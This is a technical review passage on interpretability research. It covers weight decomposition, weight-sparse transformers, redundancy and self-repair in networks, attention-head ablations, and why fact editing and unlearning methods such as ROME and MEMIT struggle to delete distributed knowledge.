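Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a network's weights instead of its activity. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

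W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Part c measures how strongly the input points along v_c and writes that amount in the direction u_c. A training procedure looks for a set of parts such that only a few are necessary on any one input. Turning the others down or off, in any combination, must not change the output much. To enforce this, an adversary searches during training for the combinations that change it most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They found about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed about 205 of them for an average token.

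A part can span several heads because the matrices that control attention cover all the heads in a layer. One head in this model gives most of its attention to the previous token, but several others in the same layer also attend to it. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would find several overlapping contributors. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a single pair of parts, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, which together determine how much a token attends to each earlier one. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. That query part is therefore a but-for cause of the attention pattern, even though it doesn't belong to any single head.

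A second pair of parts appears to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, at different distances in different heads. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from the weights and attention patterns, without a similar ablation.

This method also seems less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in transcoders the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. A count that stays about the same when researchers allow more units is better evidence about the network itself.

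The number of parts behind a particular output still depends on the test. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the parts responsible for this prediction. The first search required only that the circuit work with the other parts turned off, and the second also required it to withstand an adversary.

| Parts in the circuit | Probability of "her" with the other parts off | Probability with an adversary controlling the other parts |
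|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two short pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other promotes pronouns in response to the verb "lost". But the six parts do better than the whole model, which suggests that the circuit omits parts that favour other words. An adversary can use those omitted parts to defeat the circuit.

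Six parts are enough if all the others stay inactive. The set of 150 comes closer to sufficiency in Beckers's sense, which must hold whatever values the other variables take, but it doesn't fully meet that standard, because the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443 in only four optimisation steps. Across ordinary text, the decomposed model stayed fairly close to the original against 20 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but the divergence reached 25 against 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit noise in parts that normally do almost nothing. They have no settled rule for how much robustness to require.

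### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. At each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

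The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target accuracy with all other units fixed at their average values. They compared a sparse model with a dense model (an ordinary model with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

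The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the tasks collapsed when the team ablated only the units in the circuits. A complete spare copy of the mechanism elsewhere in the network would have prevented the collapse, so the result is evidence against that kind of redundancy.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections, few enough for a short explanation to cover every step. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

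Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and have not yet found a way to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

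### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker and mixed. But the circuit search could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units achieved more than 95% accuracy on it. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

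Part of the problem comes from the final normalising step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose 100 components each add 1 towards the right word, and the step divides the total by 20, giving a margin of 5. If we keep only ten components, the total falls to 10, and the same divisor would give a margin of 0.5. But removing the other components also shrinks the stream. If the divisor falls to 2, the margin is 5 again, and the ten components appear to contribute as much as all 100 did.

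When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. This didn't solve every problem, and in one of two models it made the circuits generalise worse to new sentences. Some units also played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. For example, one unit classified sentences as questions only after the search had removed the units around it.

The necessity test partly protects against these errors, but it can't show that the units kept in a circuit work as they normally do. The 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement are probably less exposed to the problem, because the researchers ranked neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the combination with the best score.

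### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can study single weights instead of searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight from an otherwise intact model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict where the weight matters, for example where "the current word is *import* or *from*".

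The program passed the test only if restoring the weight only where the program indicated it mattered undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The program also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

Among weights with a large effect on predictions, 20–30% passed in the sparse models, compared with 0–3% in the dense ones. The rates for all nonzero weights were lower under the strictest test, at 15% for the OpenAI model, 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for Drori's dense model and 0.4% for the dense Pythia-70m. The dense models also had very few weights with large effects, so sparse training seems to produce individual causes that are both stronger and easier to describe.

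These programs identify when a weight matters but not what it computes. Using smaller units can also increase the number of causes. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that several of its nine input weights matter for numbers of different lengths. "Detects numbers" summarizes the neuron well but leaves out these differences.

### Was the structure compact all along?

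Ordinary networks provide the best evidence that it was. Moving from output entries to neurons made circuits 100 times smaller without retraining. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also obtained smaller circuits from existing weights. It approximated a weight matrix as the product of two matrices of mostly zeros, so each unit between the two has only a few connections. In GPT-2 and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, these units gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoder features did, at the same levels of sufficiency and necessity. Exact factorisations without the zeros lacked this advantage. However, most of these tests replaced only one matrix, so they are weaker evidence about circuits that run through a whole network.

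There is also some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. The long-list error affected both. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with bridges that translate between its activity and a dense model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

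But these are simple behaviours that researchers selected. The agreement study used four sentence templates, and Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they analysed by hand partly because they looked simple. On a much broader range of text, the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found passed their tests on only about a tenth of prompts. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

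A sparse model also may not explain a dense one. Training that penalises connections favours compact solutions, so finding one shows that a compact solution is possible, but not that a dense network uses it. The bridge experiment shows that the two models share a signal for the type of quotation mark, but the dense model could compute that signal through hundreds of small contributions. To show that the dense model uses the same circuit, researchers would have to translate each step, intervene on some steps and not others, and predict its response on new prompts.

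The number of causes therefore depends partly on the units, but once researchers have fixed the units and the test, the network determines the result. Better units have not removed diffuse causation so far. Verb agreement still involves about 200 neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues' method trains its parts so that as few as possible are necessary, but it still needed 150 of them to predict one pronoun with any robustness.

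## Width, dropout and scale as sources of redundancy

Researchers can train a network to need few parts for each output, but ordinary training often leaves a network with more parts than it needs. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers that researchers widened by giving each layer more neurons.

### Spare neurons in wide image classifiers

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a classifier's last hidden layer, the one just before the output, is needed. They kept a random selection of its neurons, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random selections of each size.

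| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed to classify nearly all training images correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 |
| Photographs in 10 categories | 512 | about 100 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 1,024 | about 200 |

Doimo and colleagues call a group of at least this size a clone. A linear formula can reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from the activity of one clone, and the small remaining errors look like independent noise. A single neuron is not a copy of the layer in this sense.

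Averaging m estimates with independent errors of the same size makes the typical error 1/√m as large. Doimo and colleagues found the same pattern in their networks. The gap between each group's test error and that of 20 full networks averaged together shrank in proportion to 1/√(number of neurons). Above the critical size, keeping four times as many neurons therefore halved the gap.

There are more than 10¹⁰⁸ ways to choose 100 neurons out of 512, and most of these sets would probably be enough to produce the answer for a typical training image. The election had only 462 sufficient sets. But Doimo and colleagues removed neurons at random, so removing far fewer than 412 carefully chosen neurons might still change the answer.

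Clones appeared only when the network classified its training images perfectly, its earlier layers were also wide, and it was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The penalty is usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which may help explain why it matters. If eleven neurons carry the same signal, a weight of 11 on one of them has the same effect as a weight of 1 on each, but the squared weights add up to 121 in the first case and only 11 in the second.

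On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones. Large language models don't predict their training text perfectly either, so they may not contain clones of this kind, in which case their redundancy must have another source.

### How dropout discourages reliance on one part

One candidate is dropout, a training method that Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced to stop networks from fitting accidents of their training data. It works as follows:

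1. For each training example, keep each neuron with probability p, often 0.5, and set the others to zero.
2. Run the example through this thinned network and adjust its weights to reduce the error.
3. Make a new random selection for the next example.
4. After training, use all the neurons but multiply their outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average.

During training, the input to neuron i in the next layer is therefore

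zᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼrⱼyⱼ + bᵢ

where yⱼ is the activity of neuron j, wᵢⱼ is its weight, bᵢ is a bias, and rⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, all sharing the same weights, and the finished network approximates an average of their predictions.

The eleven components behind "Rome" show why dropout favours spreading a contribution out. Suppose one network has a single component that adds 11 to the margin, another has eleven components that add 1 each, and both have a fixed bias that subtracts 5.5. During training, the remaining components contribute more to make up for the missing ones, so at p = 0.5 each contributes twice as much as it will afterwards. The table shows how often dropout would make "Rome" lose.

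| Share of components dropped | One component adding 11 | Eleven components adding 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.002% |

Training reduces the average error, so it moves the network towards the second arrangement.

Neurons can provide redundancy without being identical copies. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) argues that duplicating each neuron would be a poor defence, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. Neurons trained with dropout would be expected to learn different things that are useful in many combinations. The paper compares this to ten conspiracies of five people, which are more likely to cause havoc than one conspiracy of fifty. If each person independently has a 50% chance of being absent, at least one small group will be complete about 27% of the time, whereas all fifty people will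 be present about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Dropout stability is a related property that a trained network can have regardless of how it was trained. Doimo and colleagues call a network ε-dropout stable if removing a random half of the neurons from each layer changes its training loss by less than ε. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that networks become more dropout stable as the number of neurons grows. Width can therefore produce this kind of robustness without dropout, and Doimo and colleagues' clones also appeared without it.

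### Redundancy in models trained without dropout

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, credit several 2019 studies, including one by Michel and colleagues, with establishing that attention heads in transformers are often redundant and that a subset is enough for good performance. Earlier work, including a 2018 ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, had encouraged researchers to expect that removing an important component would do substantial damage.

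Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the reason for the backup heads in GPT-2, which was trained with a dropout rate of 10%. But *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that rates fell from 50% in 2012 to 10% in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and that large language models now omit dropout. The *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) also lists Llama 2 as a model without dropout. Large models usually see each piece of training text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

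Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout, and the models trained without it did better on every measure of language ability. The researchers suspect that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, but their evidence is indirect. One method of editing facts worked slightly better in BERT models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without dropout.

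However, self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced each layer's activity, one layer at a time, with that layer's activity on other prompts. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer's activity was replaced, restoring about 70% of its lost contribution to the top word's logit. Dropout could still have added to the redundancy in GPT-2.

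The 70% combines two responses. Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, as backups would. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less. That part of the recovery came from weaker suppression, not from a spare copy of the missing layer.

A model's response to losing a component can itself consist of many small changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how the neurons in a model's last MLP layer responded to the loss of one attention head. In one case, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for only about half of the total change. A researcher who tried to explain the backup by listing its parts would face the same problem as with the original output.

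It is not clear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would act as a natural form of dropout and reward robustness. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

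### Does scale spread computation out?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size for how widely a computation is distributed, although researchers often expect larger models to spread each computation over more components. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, which carry the information it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

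Venkatesh removed heads from three models of each family, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens and recalling facts. The table includes only facts that all three models in a family knew.

| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
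| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The number of removals needed doesn't rise steadily with model size in either family. It also depends heavily on the test, since Pythia-6.9B needed only four when Venkatesh used all the facts the model answered correctly. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, the paper's text gives eight removals but its table gives one.

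The comparison between families is uneven because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 silences six or seven heads at once. Six such removals could silence 36 to 42 heads, more than Pythia had to lose on the repeated-token task. The difference on facts is too large for this to explain, but the families also differ in their training data and methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models.

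The bottleneck may also not be specific to these tasks. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for facts and indirect objects are in the very first layer. Bair and colleagues found "universal heads" in the first two layers of several models, and removing one of these damages many abilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing head 3 of the first layer lowered accuracy by 40.5 points in maths and 43.5 points in coding. The same head is among Venkatesh's top five for indirect objects. Removing it may therefore disrupt general processing that the task depends on, in which case the damage would not show how the model performs the task.

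Bair and colleagues set these universal heads aside and looked for heads that matter to one ability. They silenced random sets of heads, measured accuracy, and used a regression that assumes only a few heads have large effects. The table shows how far accuracy fell when they silenced the top five heads for each ability.

| Model | Total heads | Fall in maths accuracy (points) | Fall in coding accuracy (points) |
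|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 | 36.0 |

Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than four points in every case. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities more, but the table supports this only weakly. The largest model lost less in maths than any other model in its family, and a model that starts with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

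Their other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 1B and 3B Llama models, the same one or two heads mattered for all three subjects and for MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same format. In the 8B model, the researchers found no shared heads and only weak signs of heads for separate subjects. They suggest that small models may rely on heads that handle the question format, and that heads for particular kinds of knowledge may emerge only at larger scales.

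A model can rely on a few attention heads while spreading other parts of the same computation across many neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads accounted for a 35-point fall in maths accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that both heads supply numbers to the thousands of later neurons that help produce the answer. Bair and colleagues also found that their task heads performed poorly when most other heads were silenced. So a few necessary heads don't fully explain the answer, and whether scale spreads computation out may depend on whether we look at heads or neurons.

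### Many copies or one distributed computation

When removing any one unit has almost no effect, the units could be copies of one another, or each could supply a different part of a computation. The first case is easier to explain briefly, because we can describe one copy and say how many there are.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tried to distinguish these cases in a language model with 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Its MLPs contain units that compute logical combinations, such as "A and B", from signals between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the "A and B" units typically barely changed the model's prediction loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats.

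Oskin then removed these units from one layer at a time and added back only the part of their combined output that lies along r fixed directions (a rank-r reconstruction). If hundreds of units repeat a few computations, a few directions should be enough to restore the model's performance.

In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. In layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, it took about 256.

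Rank alone does not answer the question, though. Eleven components could respond to different evidence but all push towards "Rome" along the same direction, so their rank would be 1 even though none was a copy of another. A set of 256 units could also need a rank of 256 even if each had a separate job. We also need to know whether one unit can reproduce a computation by itself.

| Directions needed | One unit reproduces each computation | No unit does |
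|---|---|---|
| Few | Copies of a few computations | A few results, each assembled from different parts |
| Many | Many separate jobs | Many results, each spread over several units |

Oskin also checked this and found that single units in the first layer matched the main computations with correlations above 0.9, with about 180 units per computation. In layers 9 and 10, the best single units reached only 0.4 to 0.7, and each computation used 15 to 40 units. The first layer therefore contains copies, while computations in the later layers are distributed across units. Doimo and colleagues' clones combine both patterns, because each clone repeats the layer's information but needs many neurons to do it.

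One direction accounted for most of the variation in the units' activity at every layer, but restoring it in layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the lost performance. A single unit in that layer perfectly detected line breaks, a simple feature, while a signal for boundaries between clauses and sentences was spread over 21 units.

Oskin also trained versions of the model with a penalty on units that are active together. With the strongest penalty, the average correlation between units fell from 0.51 to 0.016, with no loss of quality on standard tests. The redundancy was therefore unnecessary for those tests, but Oskin did not check whether removing it made the model worse at unfamiliar combinations of ideas.

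The penalty made some explanations shorter. To predict "than" after "The cat is much bigger", the logic-based model used the equivalent of about 31 contributors before the penalty and 15 after it, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary transformer of the same size. Two of the leading contributors were units that respond to comparative words such as "longer" and "less". But each unit now combined about 15 inputs instead of two, which made it harder to trace the explanation back another step. Predictions such as "not" still involved hundreds of contributors. These results come from one small, unusual architecture with a single training run per setting. The same test on a large conventional model could give a different mixture of copies and distributed computations.

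## Facts stored in many places: why local edits fall short

When someone wants to correct or delete a fact, it matters whether the network holds several copies of it or spreads it over many parts. If one component held the fact, changing that component would be enough. Editing one component often makes a model give a new answer, but removing the old answer has proved harder.

### Adding up an answer

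Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured what each attention head adds directly to the logits, and which words in the prompt the contribution comes from. Four mechanisms support the answer:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
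- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the end of the prompt also promote many countries.

The model outputs "Italy" because that answer fits both the subject and the relation. Most of the mechanisms can't produce the answer alone. Subject heads, for example, don't adapt to the question, and one promotes "basketball" even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from.

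Adding up contributions doesn't always create redundancy. Chughtai and colleagues give the toy example of a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a bias subtracts 1.5. A positive total means the number is divisible by 6. For 12 the total is 0.5, and removing either part makes the answer wrong. If the bias were only −0.5, the network could lose either part and still classify 12 correctly, but it would also classify 8 and 9 as divisible by 6.

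The choice of measure can hide some mechanisms. If we compared only the logits of "Italy" and "Spain", the relation heads would seem to do almost nothing, because they raise both. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the indirect-object circuit, where comparing "Mary" with "John" leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name.

### Causal tracing and the move to Rome

These heads read information that earlier layers have already attached to the subject. To find where that happens, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

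1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one internal vector back to its clean value.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed much more to the effect at that position than attention did.

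Causal tracing is a form of denoising, so a large effect doesn't show that the model would fail without the restored activity. Researchers also usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers at once, so the results point to a range of layers rather than a single one.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could rewrite a fact in one of these layers. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The activity that the subject produces is a key, k, and the matrix turns it into a value, Wk, which carries information about the subject. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they search for a value v that makes the whole model answer "Rome", then change the matrix to

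W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly v for the Eiffel Tower's key and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues show on the project's web page that an edit also affects travel directions from Berlin and suggestions for nearby sights.

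The edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing what a model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits. In a 2022 post, *But is it really in Rome?*, Thibodeau argues that people could infer too much from the Eiffel Tower example. Chughtai and colleagues cite the post for the suggestion that ROME may simply introduce a "loud" fact.

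### Spreading an edit over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) based MEMIT, the editing method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, on the idea that several MLPs each add part of a memory to the residual stream. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It calculates the total change needed at layer 8, then makes a sixth of it in layer 3, a fifth of what remains in layer 4, and so on, so that each layer supplies about the same amount.

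After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, compared with 50.2% with ROME. This is weak evidence that the original facts were spread over the six layers MEMIT edits, because MEMIT also calculates all its edits together, while ROME had to make them one after another. Smaller changes to each layer may also do less damage wherever the facts are stored.

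*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed one of these differences by also giving MEMIT one fact at a time. MEMIT still did better on most measures, but its edits increasingly affected other facts, and eventually the model broke down. The paper conjectures that edits to a single layer are less stable because a fact occupies several layers.

Some of the damage comes from the editing methods themselves. AlphaEdit, a later method, allows changes only in directions that a sample of existing knowledge doesn't use. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that the method remained stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. It also worked unevenly on newer models, which they attribute to differences in architecture.

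### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a fact had one location, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

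The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The table shows how much of the variation in success each factor explained across layers.

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer as improbable as possible. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2% in any of them.

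Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer could then override information that the model gathers in others, even if the original fact isn't widely spread. The results were nearly the same for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Writing a fact and deleting one

The override hypothesis explains why writing a new fact is easier than deleting an old one. Suppose the eleven components from the earlier example, with the same bias against them, now favour "Paris" over "Rome" in answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower. The editing method ROME searches for a value that makes the whole model give the new answer, so it can make one component's contribution as large as necessary.

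| Change | Margin for "Paris" | Answer | Original contributions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | Paris | 11 |
| Rewrite one component to subtract 7 | −2.5 | Rome | 10 |
| Erase one component | 4.5 | Paris | 10 |
| Erase six components | −0.5 | Rome | 5 |
| Erase all eleven | −5.5 | Rome | 0 |

A single component edited to contribute strongly to "Rome" outweighs the ten that still contribute to "Paris". Erasing contributions to "Paris" changes the answer only when the erased components include a minimal cut set, which here means any six of the eleven. Even then, five contributions remain, and a prompt that adds a little support for "Paris" could bring that answer back. To delete the fact, we would have to erase all eleven contributions.

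A test based only on the answer can't distinguish the second row from the last row. Hase and colleagues' erasure experiments have this limitation, since an edit can make the true answer improbable by adding a strong signal against it, without deleting the fact. Showing that a fact has been deleted requires a stricter test, much as removing part of a circuit can reveal backups that a test of the intact circuit misses.

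### Three tests from 2026

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models had 31 million parameters and six layers. In the simplest data set, 120,000 subjects each had six attributes, each with 400 possible values. The model learned about 95% of the facts.

Changing one fact was easy. ROME failed about 5% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) succeeded with little damage, even when the researchers trained only one suitable MLP or attention layer. Making the model forget a whole attribute, by training it to give the same value for every subject, did much more damage, and accuracy on everything else fell to 70–80%.

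In a second data set, two attributes always matched, so each revealed the other. When ROME changed the first attribute of one subject, the edit always succeeded, but the second attribute changed to match only 90% of the time. When full fine-tuning made the model forget the first attribute for every subject, the second was almost unaffected, so the forgotten information could still be inferred from it.

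The third data set had facts like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer almost never changed her town. The number of subjects the model could learn also fell from 120,000 to about 80,000. This suggests that it stored many of the towns separately, because working out each town from the employer would have taken very little extra space. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can store a fact in more than one form, although these were small models trained on artificial tables.

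In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) tried to remove all of a model's information about a person, such as the actor Jackie Chan. Editing each fact separately left some of the information behind, because the edits pointed in different directions and could conflict. They instead collected facts from Wikidata, a public database, reworded them, and selected the most informative prompts. They then trained one joint edit that makes the model respond as if it lacked the information, with a penalty that keeps the changes for different prompts similar.

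With only tens of prompts per person, the joint edit caused more forgetting than earlier methods on two standard benchmarks. Like ROME and MEMIT, it changes only MLP matrices, so its advantage suggests that earlier edits failed partly because they were badly designed, not only because they left other parts of the model unchanged.

The third test varied how a question was split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits text in one standard way, but the same letters can be split in other ways. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested five models, six data sets and six techniques for editing or unlearning. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits recovered the answer the model gave before the editing or unlearning.

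Baser and colleagues could reduce these failures by including the troublesome splits in further edits, but this also changed more of the neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning suppressed the old answers more effectively, but its side effects were 5.2 times as large as those of the editing techniques. An edit that covers more routes to a fact seems to disturb more related knowledge.

### Several places or a weak edit?

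It is tempting to treat every recovered answer as proof that the model held a second copy. But ROME's formula shows how an old answer can survive in the very matrix that the researchers edited. If a different wording or split produces a key q instead of k, the edited matrix returns

W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), with s = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The number s is 1 when the keys are identical and usually smaller when they differ. At s = 0.25, the edit has a quarter of its intended effect.

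The table compares the eleven components with a single component that adds 11. In both cases, the edit subtracts 8 from one component's contribution. The other wording reduces the edit to a quarter of its strength and changes nothing else.

| Situation | Margin with eleven components | Margin with one component |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After the edit, original wording | −2.5 | −2.5 |
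| After the edit, other wording | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Other wording, edited component switched off | 4.5 | −5.5 |

The first three rows are identical, so recovering "Paris" with another wording doesn't show whether the fact was stored in one place or eleven, but the last row does. If the model still gives the old answer without the edited component, other parts of the model must support that answer. If it doesn't, the edit was probably too narrow. In a real model, researchers would have to preserve whatever else the component does, perhaps by patching in its activity from a prompt about another landmark.

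By this standard, the tokenization results show that the old knowledge was still accessible after the edits, but they don't show where it was stored. A poor training objective can also leave old knowledge accessible. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained a model to forget one of two matching attributes, they rewarded it only for changing its answers about that attribute. They suggest that full fine-tuning changed the output without removing the information behind it.

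Narrow test prompts can make an edit look better than it is. A method that trains on one phrasing and is tested on close paraphrases may pass even if other phrasings still produce the old answer. This is a flaw in the test, and it can occur however many copies of the fact the model holds. The separately stored towns in *Behemoth* are harder to explain in these ways, because the evidence comes from how much the model could learn before anyone edited it.

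### Confining knowledge during training

Researchers could avoid searching for every copy by deciding in advance where a model will store certain knowledge. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. Training normally adjusts every weight according to its gradient. Gradient routing multiplies some of those gradients by zero, so text about a chosen topic mostly updates one region of the network. After training, the researchers delete that region.

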